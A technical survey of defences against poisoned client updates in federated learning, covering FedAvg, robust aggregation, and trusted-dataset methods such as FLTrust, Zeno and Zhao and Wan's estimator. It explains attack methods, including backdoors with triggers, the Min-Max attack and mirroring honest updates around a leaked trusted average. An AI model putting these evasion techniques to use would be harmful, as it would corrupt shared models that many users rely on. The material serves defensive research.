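# Defending federated learning against poisoning with a small trusted dataset at the server

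## Federated learning, poisoned updates and the server's trusted dataset

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate owners. The owners, called clients, may be phones, hospitals or companies. Each client trains the model on its own data and sends a central server only the resulting change to the model's parameters, called an update. The server combines the updates and never sees the data. McMahan, Moore and colleagues named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They had phones in mind, because what people type and photograph is good training material for keyboards and photo apps but is often too private or too bulky to copy to a data centre. According to *FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020), Google has since used the method for next-word prediction in Gboard, its Android keyboard;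 the Chinese bank WeBank has used it for credit risk; and more than ten pharmaceutical companies have used it for drug discovery.

Because the server cannot see the clients' data, it cannot check that an update came from honest training. A malicious client can corrupt the shared model by sending arbitrary updates, an attack known as poisoning. One family of defences gives the server a small trusted dataset and uses it to judge the clients' updates.

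### One round of training

Training runs in rounds. In each round, the server sends the current model, a long list of parameters *w*, to all the clients or a random sample of them. Each of these clients trains the model on its own data, which produces a slightly different model *wᵢ*, and returns the update *gᵢ = wᵢ − w*. The server then combines the updates into one using a formula called the aggregation rule, and adds the result to the model.

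The standard aggregation rule is FedAvg, short for federated averaging. Each update counts in proportion to the amount of data behind it:

$$g = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|D_i|}{N}\, g_i, \qquad w \leftarrow w + \alpha g$$

Here |Dᵢ| is the number of training examples that client *i* holds, *N* is the total across the *n* clients, and α is a step size that the server chooses. A client with 300 of 1,000 examples has a weight of 0.3. With α = 1, the rule averages the clients' trained models. A client can take a single gradient step or make several passes over its data before it reports. McMahan and colleagues found that several passes cut the number of communication rounds by a factor of 10 to 100 compared with a single step per round. Much of the theory on poisoning still assumes a single step because that version is easier to analyse.

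### How one client can move the average

Suppose four clients with equal amounts of data train a model with a single parameter. Three are honest and send 2, 3 and 4. The fourth is malicious and sends *x*. FedAvg returns (9 + *x*)/4. To make the result equal a target *U*, the attacker sends 4*U* − 9. For example, it sends −49 to get −10.

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that a single malicious client can force any weighted sum of client updates with fixed, non-zero weights to equal any vector, however many parameters the model has. ("Byzantine" is the literature's word for a participant that may behave arbitrarily.) Their attacker knows the other clients' updates, but this knowledge matters less late in training, when the honest updates nearly cancel out. As Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues (2026) explain in *Upholding Robustness in Federated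 Learning*, an attacker can then multiply the change it wants by roughly the number of clients and get about that change.

A malicious client may be a real device that an attacker has taken over or a fake one that the attacker has registered, and one attacker may run many of them together. The defences discussed here assume that the server is honest and offer no protection if it is corrupt.

### Kinds of poisoning

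In data poisoning, a malicious client alters its training examples, for instance by relabelling images of the digit 1 as 7, and then trains as instructed. In update poisoning, which papers usually call "model poisoning", it manipulates the update directly. Cao and colleagues point out that update poisoning includes data poisoning, since a client can always compute the update that poisoned data would produce and send that. A defence that withstands arbitrary updates therefore also withstands poisoned data, but the converse does not hold.

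Attacks also differ in their aim. An untargeted attack lowers the model's overall accuracy. A targeted attack makes the model give the attacker's chosen answer on particular inputs without changing its behaviour on others. The most studied targeted attack is the backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only when an input carries a chosen trigger. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan et al., 2018) describes backdoors that made an image classifier give a chosen label to images with certain features, and a word predictor finish certain sentences with a chosen word. Ordinary test accuracy is nearly useless for detecting a backdoor, because the model still does well on ordinary inputs. Researchers therefore also report the attack success rate, which is the share of targeted inputs on which the model gives the attacker's answer.

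Studies differ on how dangerous poisoned data is on its own. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that poisoning the update worked far better than poisoning only the data, and *XFED* (2026) describes data poisoning by clients that do not coordinate as often having limited effect, especially against robust aggregation rules. The broadest comparison, *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), tested 15 attacks against 17 defences on two image benchmarks, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). Averaged over the defences, flipping labels succeeded only 27% of the time on MNIST and 9% on CIFAR-10. But BadNets, which adds a trigger to some training images and changes their labels, succeeded 73% and 74% of the time, compared with 58% and 57% for the scaled-up update attack of Bagdasaryan and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues attribute this difference to BadNets having fewer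 settings to get wrong. Defences therefore need to cover simple data poisoning as well as more elaborate attacks on updates.

### Rules that look for outliers

The obvious repair is to replace the average with a statistic that a few extreme values cannot shift far. The median rule takes the middle client value for each parameter separately. The trimmed mean drops the *k* largest and *k* smallest values of each parameter and averages the rest. Yin, Chen and colleagues analysed both rules in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018). Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed, compares whole updates. It scores each update by adding up the squared distances to its *n* − *f* − 2 nearest neighbours, where *f* is the number of malicious clients to be tolerated, and uses the update with the lowest score as the result for the round. Practitioners tend to prefer Multi-Krum, which averages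 several of the lowest-scoring updates. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) gave the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust.

For the four numbers above, −49, 2, 3 and 4, the median and the trimmed mean with *k* = 1 are both 2.5, and Krum returns one of the honest values. All three results are close to the honest average of 3.

These rules all treat distance from the other updates as the sign of malice, and they need most of the clients to be honest. The trimmed mean must cut at least as many values from each end as there are malicious clients, which is possible only if fewer than half of the clients are malicious. Krum's guarantee requires 2*f* + 2 < *n*, so even one malicious client calls for at least five clients in total (the example with four is outside the guarantee, though Krum happens to get it right). No rule of this type can tolerate a malicious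 majority, because that majority can make the honest clients the outliers.

For the defence to work in practice, the server must also see each update separately. Many federated systems use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that lets the server see only the sum of the updates. Bagdasaryan and colleagues observe that a server in that position cannot look for anomalies. The same limit applies to any defence that scores individual updates, with or without trusted data.

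A malicious update need not stand out, even when most clients are honest. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) describes attacks that degrade the model while keeping their updates' values, distances or directions plausible. The Min-Max attack, for example, pushes its update as far as possible in a harmful direction while keeping its distance from every honest update within the largest distance between any two honest updates. In experiments by Cao and colleagues, an attack designed specifically for Krum raised the error rate of a digit classifier trained with Krum from 10% to 90%, the rate expected from random guessing among ten digits.

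### When honest clients look like outliers

In practice, honest updates are often further apart than we have assumed so far, because clients hold different data. A phone's data reflects one person's habits, and McMahan and colleagues treated the fact that no user's data represents the whole population as a defining feature of federated learning. Papers call such data "non-IID", for "not independent and identically distributed"; we call it differing client data. Clients can differ in which classes they hold, in what examples of the same class look like, or in how much data they have. To imitate this in experiments, researchers usually split a standard dataset at random using a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter α (unrelated to the step size above) sets how uneven the shares are. According to *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues, 2026), an α of 0.1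 or less concentrates each client's data in a few classes, while an α above 100 makes the clients nearly alike.

*Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) gives a simple example of how robust aggregation can fail when clients' data differ. Suppose about half the clients hold the value +1 and the others −1. The true mean is close to 0, but the median and Krum both return +1 or −1, ignoring about half the clients even though all of them are honest.

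The same thing happens with real models. Karimireddy and colleagues trained a digit classifier with 20 honest clients on a version of MNIST in which each digit was rarer than the one before. When the clients had similar data, the median and Krum came within about a percentage point of the plain average's 98.8% accuracy. When their data differed, the average stayed at 98.8%, but Krum fell to 89.9% and the median to 80.4%, because those models had learned the two or three most common digits and largely ignored the others. An attacker can exploit this weakness by copying honest updates. In a second experiment, on balanced data, 5 of 25 clients copied one honest client's update in every round. When the clients' data differed, accuracy fell to 37% under Krum and 64% under the median, while the plain average still reached 93%. Searching for outliers cannot catch this attack, because the malicious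 updates are identical to an honest one.

Theory supports the same conclusion. Bareilles and colleagues divide the squared distance between a rule's output and the honest clients' average by the variance of the honest updates, and judge the rule by the worst case of this ratio. They show that no rule can bring this worst case below *f*/(*n* − 2*f*). With 20 clients, the bound is one third if 4 are malicious and 2 if 8 are. Because the error is measured relative to the variance, this kind of guarantee permits a large error when honest clients' data differ widely, even if the rule works as designed. Larger training batches reduce the variance from random sampling, but not the variance from clients having different data.

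This does not rule out every defence that relies on the clients alone. In both of those experiments, centred clipping, which limits how far any one update can move the result from a starting guess, stayed within about a point of the plain average. Still, the gap is wide in the larger benchmark too. Zhang and colleagues report that on MNIST, with clients sending single gradient steps, the median's average accuracy under update poisoning was 92% when the clients' data were alike and 52% when the data differed.

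### The trusted dataset and its four assumptions

Outlier rules fail in all these cases because all the server's information comes from the clients, which leaves it no independent basis for preferring one group of them to another. A trusted dataset provides that basis. It is a small set of correctly labelled examples of the task that the server holds itself. Papers also call it a root, auxiliary, validation or base set. The server can test how each client's update changes the model's errors on these examples. It can also train on them, as a client would, and compare the clients' updates with the resulting reference update. FLTrust, the best-known defence of this type, weights clients' updates using this comparison.

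An honest update can then pass even if most of the others are malicious. Of the 17 defences that Zhang and colleagues list, FLTrust is the only one without a stated limit on the number of malicious clients. In the comparison where the median fell from 92% to 52%, FLTrust fell from 95% to 88%. They attribute its strength partly to the server's data having the same distribution as the clients' data. The benchmark therefore shows how well FLTrust can work when the server has such data, but not how often a server will have it.

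Defences of this kind rest on four assumptions, which organise everything that follows:

1. The server can obtain the dataset.
2. The dataset resembles the clients' data.
3. The dataset is clean, meaning free of poisoned examples.
4. Attackers do not know what is in it.

Federated learning is used because data are hard to collect, which makes it awkward to require a trusted dataset at the server, but the server needs very little data. Cao and colleagues ask for about 100 examples, and suggest hiring people to label some digits or, as Google did for Gboard, having employees type on the keyboard. That is cheap for digits and text, but may not be for other kinds of data. Nguyen and colleagues complain that many defences for models trained on graphs, such as citation networks, "unrealistically assume access to a clean validation set".

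The data that are easiest for the server to collect may not resemble the clients' data. McMahan and colleagues warned that people write differently in chat messages than on Wikipedia, and that the photos on their phones are probably unlike those on the photo-sharing site Flickr. Google's employees can supply clean text, but they may not type like Gboard's users in general. If the trusted dataset leaves out some group of clients, their honest updates may look wrong to the server. Using the median leads to the same error, but with the majority of clients as the standard instead of the server's dataset. When clients differ a great deal from one another, a single small dataset can at best resemble their combined data, not each client's.

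Cao and colleagues explicitly require the trusted dataset to be free of poison, though they allow its distribution to differ somewhat from that of the clients' data. A poisoned example at a client affects one update among many, but the server uses its own dataset to judge every update, so a poisoned example there affects all of those judgements and may bias them towards the malicious clients.

Papers more often assume that the trusted dataset is secret than state it. An attacker who has the trusted examples and the current model can estimate the reference update and design malicious updates that agree with it just enough to be accepted. FLTrust does not rely on secrecy in its hardest test, which gives the attacker the reference update itself and the updates of all the honest clients.

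## When trusted data is needed, and how much it can achieve

A server needs trusted data when it cannot assume that most of its clients are honest. Suppose half the clients report values around +1, the other half report values around −1, and one of the two groups is malicious. The server could receive the same reports whichever group is malicious, so any rule that correctly returns +1 when the −1 group is malicious also returns +1 when the +1 group is malicious and the right answer is −1. Returning the midpoint fails because the attacker can move its group's values arbitrarily far and drag the midpoint along. Adding more clients in the same proportions does not help. Both groups could also be honest, as in the example by Karimireddy and colleagues, where the right answer was 0.

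In *Learning from Untrusted Data*, Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016) gave this argument for an honest fraction of exactly one half. From here on, α is the honest fraction, not the step size or the Dirichlet parameter above. The problem gets worse as α falls. If only a fifth of the clients are honest, the attacker can arrange the rest into four groups that look as plausible as the honest one, leaving the server with five candidate answers.

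When α is above one half, the server does not, in principle, need trusted data. Charikar and colleagues prove that it can then estimate the honest mean to within a constant multiple of σ, where σ bounds the standard deviation of the honest updates in every direction. This guarantee is weak when clients' data differ widely, as are the guarantees for outlier rules.

The honest majority must also hold among the clients sampled in every round, not just in the whole population. If 30% of a large population is malicious and the server samples ten clients per round, at least half of the sample will be malicious in about 15% of rounds. A server that samples few clients per round, or lets anyone register a client, should probably not rely on an honest majority.

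The impossibility argument concerns the worst case, and a malicious majority can still fail if its attack is crude. Shestakov, Aletov and Beznosikov (2026), in *On Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms for Byzantine-Robust Optimization*, trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with ten clients. Without trusted data, centred clipping combined with bucketing, which first averages updates in small random groups, reached 89.7% accuracy although 60% of the clients had flipped their labels. But accuracy fell to 14.3% when the same share of clients sent the mean of the honest updates shifted by a small multiple of their standard deviation, and to 10%, which is chance level, when 70% sent a negative multiple of the honest mean.

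### A short list of answers, and a few examples to choose between them

If the server cannot find the one right answer, it may still be able to narrow the answers down. In *list-decodable learning*, an algorithm outputs a short list of candidates and guarantees that at least one is within a given error of the truth. For the two groups above, the list is +1 and −1. (LiD-FL, one of the defences without trusted data discussed later, applies this idea to federated learning.)

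The list can be short because malicious values do little harm unless they are far from the honest ones, and then they form a separate cluster that the algorithm can recognise. Only about 1/α clusters, including the honest one, can be as large as the honest cluster, so a list of about that length can cover them all.

*Semi-verified learning* uses a few trusted examples to choose an estimate from the list. In Charikar and colleagues' definition, the learner has *n* data points, of which an unknown subset of αn come from the distribution of interest and the rest are arbitrary. It also has *k* verified points that certainly come from that distribution. In federated learning, the unverified points are the clients' updates, the verified points are gradients computed on trusted examples, and the goal is to estimate the mean of the honest updates.

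The two problems are closely related. About log *m* verified points are enough to choose one answer from a list of *m* candidates. Conversely, a learner that needs *k* verified points can work without them if it is allowed to return a list of candidate answers. It draws random sets of *k* points from the untrusted data and computes an answer from each set. After about (1/α)^*k* draws, at least one set will probably contain only honest points. With α = 0.3 and *k* = 3, that takes about 37 draws.

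Choosing from a list takes much less data than estimating a long vector. If the server averages the gradients of *N* trusted examples, the error in each parameter is about σ/√N, and over *d* parameters these errors add up to about σ√(d/N). For a million parameters and 100 trusted examples, that is 100σ. When α is at most one half, Charikar and colleagues prove an error bound of about σ/√α, ignoring logarithmic factors, however many parameters there are. With α = 0.3, this is about 1.8σ, although the omitted constant could be large.

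For a single parameter, 100 trusted examples alone give an error of 0.1σ, and clients that are mostly malicious add nothing. But the clients are valuable because the model has many parameters and the server has few examples.

Some problems can be solved even when the honest fraction α is very small. *A Data Prism* (Meister and Valiant, 2017) studies reviewers who each answer *r* randomly chosen yes/no questions, and a learner who knows the true answers to a constant number of questions. If reliable reviewers never make mistakes, the learner can recover nearly all the answers as long as α exceeds 1/2^*r*, which is 1/1024 when each reviewer answers ten questions.

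To see why, take *r* = 2. Two yes/no questions have four possible pairs of answers. If more than a quarter of the reviewers are reliable, the true pair gets more than a quarter of the votes, so the learner can rule out at least one of the other pairs. Doing this for every two questions leaves few consistent sets of answers, and the known answers are enough to choose among them. At α = 1/4 or below, the unreliable reviewers can make all four pairs equally common, so the votes contain no information. The method needs more than *q*^*r* reviewers for *q* questions, which means more than 10³⁰ reviewers for 1,000 questions and *r* = 10.

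### Using trusted data only where the clients leave doubt

Zhao and Wan (2023), in *High Dimensional Distributed Gradient Descent with Arbitrary Number of Byzantine Attackers*, turned semi-verified learning into an aggregation rule. Their estimator skips the list. It takes most of the answer from the clients and uses trusted data only in the few directions where the clients' updates remain unreliable. A direction here is a weighted combination of the model's parameters. After discarding updates of extreme length, a precaution that mainly simplifies the proof, the server proceeds as follows:

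1. It computes the mean and the covariance matrix of the remaining updates. The matrix's eigenvectors are the directions in which the updates vary most, and its eigenvalues are the variances in those directions.
2. It counts the directions in which the variance reaches a limit λ. If there are fewer than *p* of them, where *p* is a number fixed in advance, it goes to step 4.
3. It gives each update a suspicion score: the squared distance from the mean in the *p* most variable directions, after rescaling each direction to a variance of one. It removes each update with a probability proportional to its score and returns to step 1. (In practice, Zhao and Wan suggest, the server can simply remove the updates with the highest scores.)
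4. It takes the *p* most variable directions from the trusted data and all the others from the clients that remain.

If *P* is the projection onto the *p* most variable directions, the final estimate is

$$\hat{\mu} = P\,\mu_{\text{trusted}} + (I - P)\,\mu_{\text{clients}}$$

Suppose 70% of the clients are malicious and match the honest ones on every parameter except one, for which they all report the same false value. The updates then vary too much in only one direction. The server removes no clients, takes that parameter from its trusted data, and takes nearly everything else from the clients. To do more damage, the attacker has to push the mean in many directions, which raises the variance in those directions and triggers the removals in step 3.

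The server could also remove honest updates, so the proof has to show that it removes malicious ones at a higher rate. Rescaling keeps the average score of the remaining updates at exactly *p*. Zhao and Wan show that a well-behaved core of the honest updates has an average score below *p*/2 if λ exceeds about 32σ² and *p* exceeds 8/α. The server therefore removes these updates at less than half the average rate, and the remaining set becomes cleaner.

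This approach has two advantages over building a list first. A single trusted example is enough for the guarantee, whereas choosing from a list of about 1/α candidates requires about log(1/α) trusted examples. And with more than one trusted example, the server does not need to know α precisely, because a wide range of values for *p* works.

### How good the guarantee is

Zhao and Wan bound the expected squared error of the estimate by

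$$\frac{3\sigma^2 p}{N} + \frac{15\lambda}{2\alpha}$$

plus a term that vanishes quickly as the number of clients grows. The first part is the sampling error of the trusted data, which now has to cover *p* directions instead of *d*. The second part is the damage that attackers can do in the other directions without triggering removals. More trusted examples reduce only the first part.

The size of the second part depends on how the attacker obtained its clients. If the malicious clients are a random subset, or fakes added to an undisturbed honest population, λ can be a constant multiple of σ² and the error is of order σ/√α. If the attacker can inspect all the clients and choose which to take over, it can pick those whose updates lie on one side of the mean, which skews the remaining honest updates. Then λ has to be larger by a factor of about 1/α, and the error is of order σ/α. For α = 0.1,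 the two rates are 3.2σ and 10σ. Zhao and Wan expect real attacks to fall between the two.

They also prove that no estimator can guarantee an error below σ/√(2α) in the random case or σ/(√2·α) in the chosen case. These lower bounds match the rates above up to constants, so they call their method optimal. However, the proof holds only for very small trusted datasets, with *N* at most ln(d/4) / [2α(ln(2/α) + 1)]. With α = 0.3 and 25,000 parameters, the limit is five examples. The proof therefore does not rule out a better method for a server with 50 or 100 trusted examples.

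The bound's constants also matter. With α = 0.3, the second part of the bound is at least 800σ², so the guaranteed error is about 28σ, not 1.8σ. A plain average of 50 trusted examples guarantees a smaller error for models with fewer than about 40,000 parameters.

When clients average over many examples, the numbers improve, because averaging reduces the noise in each update. If each client computes its gradient from *m* examples and the malicious clients are a random subset, the error of the final model is of order

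$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\alpha}}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{N}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{m}}\right)$$

up to logarithmic factors, where σ now describes the gradient of a single example. Take 10,000 parameters, α = 0.3, and 100 examples at the server and at each client. Leaving out constants, the rate is 0.37σ, compared with 10σ for the trusted data alone.

This result requires more clients than parameters, because the number of clients has to grow in proportion to *d*/α, which is about 33,000 in this example. Zhao and Wan acknowledge that they have no satisfactory bound when *d* is much larger than the number of clients. This is usually the case for neural networks, which often have millions or billions of parameters. The estimator still runs, but the theorem then requires a limit λ so high that it permits a great deal of undetected damage.

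### Are the clients adding anything?

Zhao and Wan's main criticism of earlier methods is that their guarantees are hardly better than what the server could achieve by ignoring the clients. One such method, a distance filter from 2019, keeps the updates closest to the gradient the server computes from its trusted data. Another, Zeno, scores updates by their estimated effect on the loss on trusted examples. Both have a guaranteed error of order √(*d*/*N*), the same as training on the trusted data alone. FLTrust's theorem has the same dependence on *d* and *N*.

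This is because these methods compare updates with the trusted gradient in all directions at once, and that gradient has an error of about σ√(d/N). A filter that accepts honest updates must tolerate deviations of this size, so an attacker can deviate by the same amount in whichever direction does the most harm.

More recent theory has not removed the problem. Shestakov and colleagues analyse Grad-BANT, a method that weights each update by its agreement with the trusted gradient. They assume that the squared gap between the trusted gradient and the true gradient ∇f is at most η₀ + η₁‖∇f‖², with η₁ below 1. Their bound on the average squared gradient during training contains a floor of 2η₀/(1 − η₁), which does not shrink with more training. For *N* random examples from the right distribution, η₀ is of order σ²d/N, so the floor on the gradient norm is again of order √(d/N). If the examples come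 from the wrong distribution, η₀ also includes the mismatch. The honest fraction appears only in a term that shrinks as training continues, so fewer honest clients slow training but do not raise the floor.

A weak guarantee does not imply poor results, however, and in one test the clients added a great deal. Shestakov and colleagues trained the same CIFAR-10 classifier with and without clients, 60% of whom had flipped their labels:

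| Trusted images | Best accuracy, trusted images alone | Best accuracy, Grad-BANT with clients |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 28.7% | 84.4% |
| 500 | 43.9% | 84.1% |
| 1,000 | 54.2% | 83.9% |
| 1,500 | 60.9% | 84.0% |
| 2,000 | 65.3% | 83.8% |

These are the highest accuracies reached during training. With 100 images, Grad-BANT's accuracy had dropped to 68.3% by the last round, so a server without a way to choose when to stop training would have gained less, but still a lot.

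Label flipping is a crude attack. When 60% of the clients instead sent the slightly shifted honest mean described earlier, Grad-BANT reached only 53.9% accuracy, about the same as training on 1,000 trusted images without any clients. Another rule in the same comparison reached 90% against this attack, so the gain depends on the rule as well as the data. Tests of such defences should include training on the trusted data alone as a baseline, to show whether the clients improve accuracy.

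Zhao and Wan included this baseline in their tests. They divided 50,000 artificial examples of a linear regression problem among 500 clients, gave the server 50 trusted examples, and made either 350 or 150 clients malicious. With 350 malicious clients, their estimator did about as well as Zeno and the distance filter at 25 parameters and better at 50. At 100 or more parameters, only their estimator still converged reasonably. With 150 malicious clients, all three methods worked, and theirs was somewhat better.

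The pattern fits the paper's argument. Fifty examples cannot determine 100 unknowns in a linear regression, so a method that relies on the trusted gradient in every direction should fail at about this point. At 25 parameters there was little room for improvement, because with α = 0.3 the theorem requires *p* to be at least 27, which would mean using trusted data in every direction.

The same test on MNIST used a small neural network with about 25,000 parameters, again with 500 clients and 50 trusted images. With 350 malicious clients, the distance filter made no useful progress in the first ten iterations, Zeno did much better, and the paper's estimator did better still. This is encouraging because 500 clients is far fewer than the roughly 85,000 suggested by *d*/α.

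The attack in all these tests was weak, though. Malicious clients sent random noise centred on zero, which largely cancels out when the server averages hundreds of updates. In the regression test, even a plain average over all 500 clients would have been close to 0.3 times the honest mean, which points in the right direction. Zhao and Wan did not include the plain average in their comparison. Their tests are good evidence that the earlier filters work poorly when parameters outnumber trusted examples, but little evidence of how well the new estimator would work against a capable attacker.

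### Why the trusted data must stay secret

The guarantee also assumes that the attacker does not know the trusted examples. Suppose the honest clients' values average 1.0 and the server's trusted examples, by chance, average 1.2. An attacker that controls half the clients and knows the trusted average can send 2.4 − *x* for each honest value *x*, so that 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 become 1.5, 1.4 and 1.3. The server then receives one group of values around 1.0 and another around 1.4, equally spread out and equally far from 1.2. The trusted data cannot show which group is honest, so the server can do no better than return 1.2, which it could have computed without any clients.

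An attacker that does not know the trusted average cannot set this up reliably. Its best guess is the true mean, 1.0, and mirroring honest values around 1.0 only produces a harmless copy of the honest group. The attacker could still place its group at 1.4, but the trusted average is closer to that group than to the honest one only if it exceeds 1.2. If the trusted average's sampling error has a standard deviation of 0.2, that happens about one time in six.

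The attacker needs to know only the average over the trusted examples, which in federated learning is the reference update. In FLTrust's hardest test, the attacker knows this update. When at least half the clients are malicious, no defence can guarantee better results against such an attacker than the trusted data alone would give. Good results in such a test therefore mean that the particular attack did not make full use of this knowledge.

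Secrecy is also harder to maintain over many rounds than in a single estimate. Zhao and Wan's algorithm uses the same trusted examples in every round and sends the resulting model to every client, including the malicious ones. An attacker that also knows the honest updates can estimate what the clients contributed to the last step and subtract it to approximate the trusted gradient in the uncertain directions. That gradient is from the previous round, but it will be close to the current one if the model changes slowly. Using fresh trusted examples in each round would stop this leak but would require many more of them.

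### Progress in 2025

The estimators above have an error that more trusted examples cannot push below a certain level. Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, showed that this is not inevitable. They assume that the honest points follow a Gaussian distribution with a variance of one in every direction. Earlier algorithms for this problem had errors of at least the order of √log(1/α), which is unavoidable if the list may only grow polynomially with 1/α. Chen and colleagues allow a longer list and can then reach any error ε. The length they need is

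$$L = \exp\left(O\left(\frac{\log^2(1/\alpha)}{\varepsilon^2}\right)\right)$$

which does not depend on the number of parameters. They also prove that no algorithm can manage with a substantially shorter list.

For semi-verified learning, this means that on the order of log(L)/ε², or log²(1/α)/ε⁴, trusted examples are enough to reach error ε in any dimension. With α = 0.25, ε = 0.5 and all hidden constants set to one, that is about 31 examples, whereas averaging trusted data alone would take four examples per parameter. But halving the error takes 16 times as many trusted examples with semi-verified learning, compared with four times as many with a plain average.

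No federated system could use the algorithm as it stands. The number of untrusted points it needs grows exponentially with *L*, which is itself exponential in 1/ε². In the example just given, *L* is about 2,200 and the required number of client updates has more than 900 digits. Real updates are also not Gaussian with equal variance in every direction. Still, the result shows that a small trusted dataset could in principle achieve much more than it does with current methods.

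*Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates* (Chaudhuri, Li and Courtade, 2025) helps explain when the server should use its clients' data. In the paper's model, each data point has its own known probability of being corrupt. Semi-verified learning is the special case in which this probability is zero for a few trusted points and close to one for the rest. If the server knows only that honest values lie within some fixed distance of the origin, the best strategy, up to a constant factor, is to discard every point whose probability of being corrupt exceeds a well-chosen cutoff. When nearly all the clients are malicious, this strategy keeps only the trusted data.

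This does not contradict the results of Charikar and colleagues or of Zhao and Wan, because the assumptions differ. The hard case in the proof by Chaudhuri and colleagues puts all the variation between honest points along a single line, which reduces the problem to one dimension, where client data adds little. The other two papers assume that the variance is at most σ² in every direction, so most of the trusted data's error can come from small errors in very many directions, which clients can correct. When most clients are malicious, combining their data with trusted data is therefore useful only if the honest noise is spread over many directions. Chaudhuri and colleagues left the best achievable error for semi-verified learning as an open problem, and Chen and colleagues have made progress on it only for their Gaussian case.

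All the semi-verified results assume that the trusted examples come from the same distribution as the honest clients' data. In Zhao and Wan's estimator, a biased trusted dataset does harm only in the *p* directions that the server takes from it, but attackers can influence which directions those are. *Enhancing Robustness of Federated Learning via Server Learning* (2026) drops this assumption and allows the server's data to be small, synthetic or different from the clients' data. The server trains on this data and uses the resulting model to filter out harmful updates, so honest clients can be a majority after filtering even if they were a minority before it. Such data is closer to what a real server can expect to have, but the guarantees above no longer apply.

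## Ranking and rejecting updates by their effect on trusted data

The most direct way to use trusted data is to try out an update, measure the model's errors on the trusted examples, and reject the update if the errors go up. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues proposed this in 2008, before federated learning existed, to protect SpamBayes, an email filter that learns from messages labelled as spam or legitimate.

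They showed that an attacker who controls 1% of the training messages can make the filter useless by sending emails that contain a whole dictionary. The filter trains on these emails as spam, comes to treat ordinary words as signs of spam, and then blocks legitimate mail. Their defence, Reject on Negative Impact, tests each new message before the filter learns from it:

1. Draw 20 training messages and 50 test messages from the mail already collected.
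2. Train one filter on the 20 messages and another on the same 20 plus the new one.
3. Compare the two filters' errors on the test messages.
4. Repeat this five times with new draws, and discard the new message if the average damage is large.

Each dictionary email reduced the number of legitimate messages the filter classified correctly by an average of at least 6.8 per test. Ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4, so a threshold between the two caught every dictionary email and no ordinary spam.

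The defence failed against a narrower attack. For example, a company might try to stop a customer from receiving a competitor's bid by sending the customer spam that contains words likely to appear in the bid, such as the competitor's name and products. The filter learns to block the bid, but its errors on the 50 test messages barely change because none of them resembles the bid.

### Zeno's score

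In federated learning, the server has to test whole updates instead of single examples. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Zeno*, gave each update a score and averaged only the best. In their setting, each client *i* sends a gradient *uᵢ*, and the server subtracts a multiple γ of the combined gradient from the model *w*. The score is

$$\text{score}(u_i) = \ell(w) - \ell(w - \gamma u_i) - \rho\,\lVert u_i \rVert^2$$

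where ℓ is the average loss on a few trusted examples and ρ is a small constant. The first two terms measure how much the trusted loss would fall if the server applied this update alone. The last term penalises large updates, because a harmful update does less damage if it is small. The server ranks the *m* updates by score, drops the *b* lowest and averages the rest. It must choose *b* to be at least the number of malicious clients.

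For example, take a model with one parameter, currently *w* = 1, and a trusted loss of *w*², with γ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.01. The trusted loss before any update is 1. Clients A and B are honest, while C and D are malicious:

| Client | Gradient sent | Trusted loss after update | Fall in loss | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.2 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.34 |
| B | 1.8 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
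| C | 18 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 3.24 | −2.88 |
| D | −22 | 10.24 | −9.24 | 4.84 | −14.08 |

With *b* = 2, the server averages A and B, subtracts 0.1 × 2 and moves the model to 0.8. The plain average of all four gradients is zero, so FedAvg would not move the model. Without the penalty, client C would rank second because its update lowers the trusted loss more than B's does, even though it overshoots the minimum and lands almost as far away on the other side.

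Xie and colleagues tested Zeno on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients that held similar data. Each client used 100 images per round, and the server used four trusted images. Malicious clients trained on flipped labels in one test and all sent the same gradient with its sign reversed in another. With 8 malicious clients, Zeno did about as well as Krum against flipped labels. With 12, it did much better than the plain average, the median and Krum, and against reversed gradients it was the only rule that kept training from diverging. Without an attack, it converged as fast as the plain average.

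These attacks did not make the gradients longer. Honest gradients can then cancel many of the malicious ones, and the plain average did well against 8 malicious clients. The tests therefore provide little evidence about how well the size penalty works.

Scoring takes fairly little compute. The server computes the loss of 21 models (the current one and one for each client) on four images, or 84 evaluations in total. That is less work than one client does to compute gradients for 100 images. Krum computes 190 distances between pairs of updates.

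### What Zeno's proof assumes

The proof requires the trusted loss to be an unbiased estimate of the overall loss. Any one draw of trusted examples may be unrepresentative, but the average loss over many draws must match the loss on the clients' combined data. The server must also draw the examples after the updates arrive, so that no client can tailor its update to them.

Meeting the second condition takes more data than "four examples per round" suggests. In the CIFAR-10 tests, one pass over the training data took 25 rounds, so the server drew 100 trusted images per pass. A server with only 100 trusted images would soon have to reuse them, and reusing them puts their secrecy at risk.

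Under these assumptions, the average squared gradient falls during training until it reaches a floor of

$$2V\,\frac{(b-q+1)(m-q)}{(m-b)^2}$$

where *q* is the true number of malicious clients and *V* bounds the variance of the honest gradients. With 12 malicious clients out of 20, the floor is *V*/4 if the server sets *b* to exactly 12, but 5*V* if it plays safe with 16. Overestimating the number of attackers can therefore be expensive.

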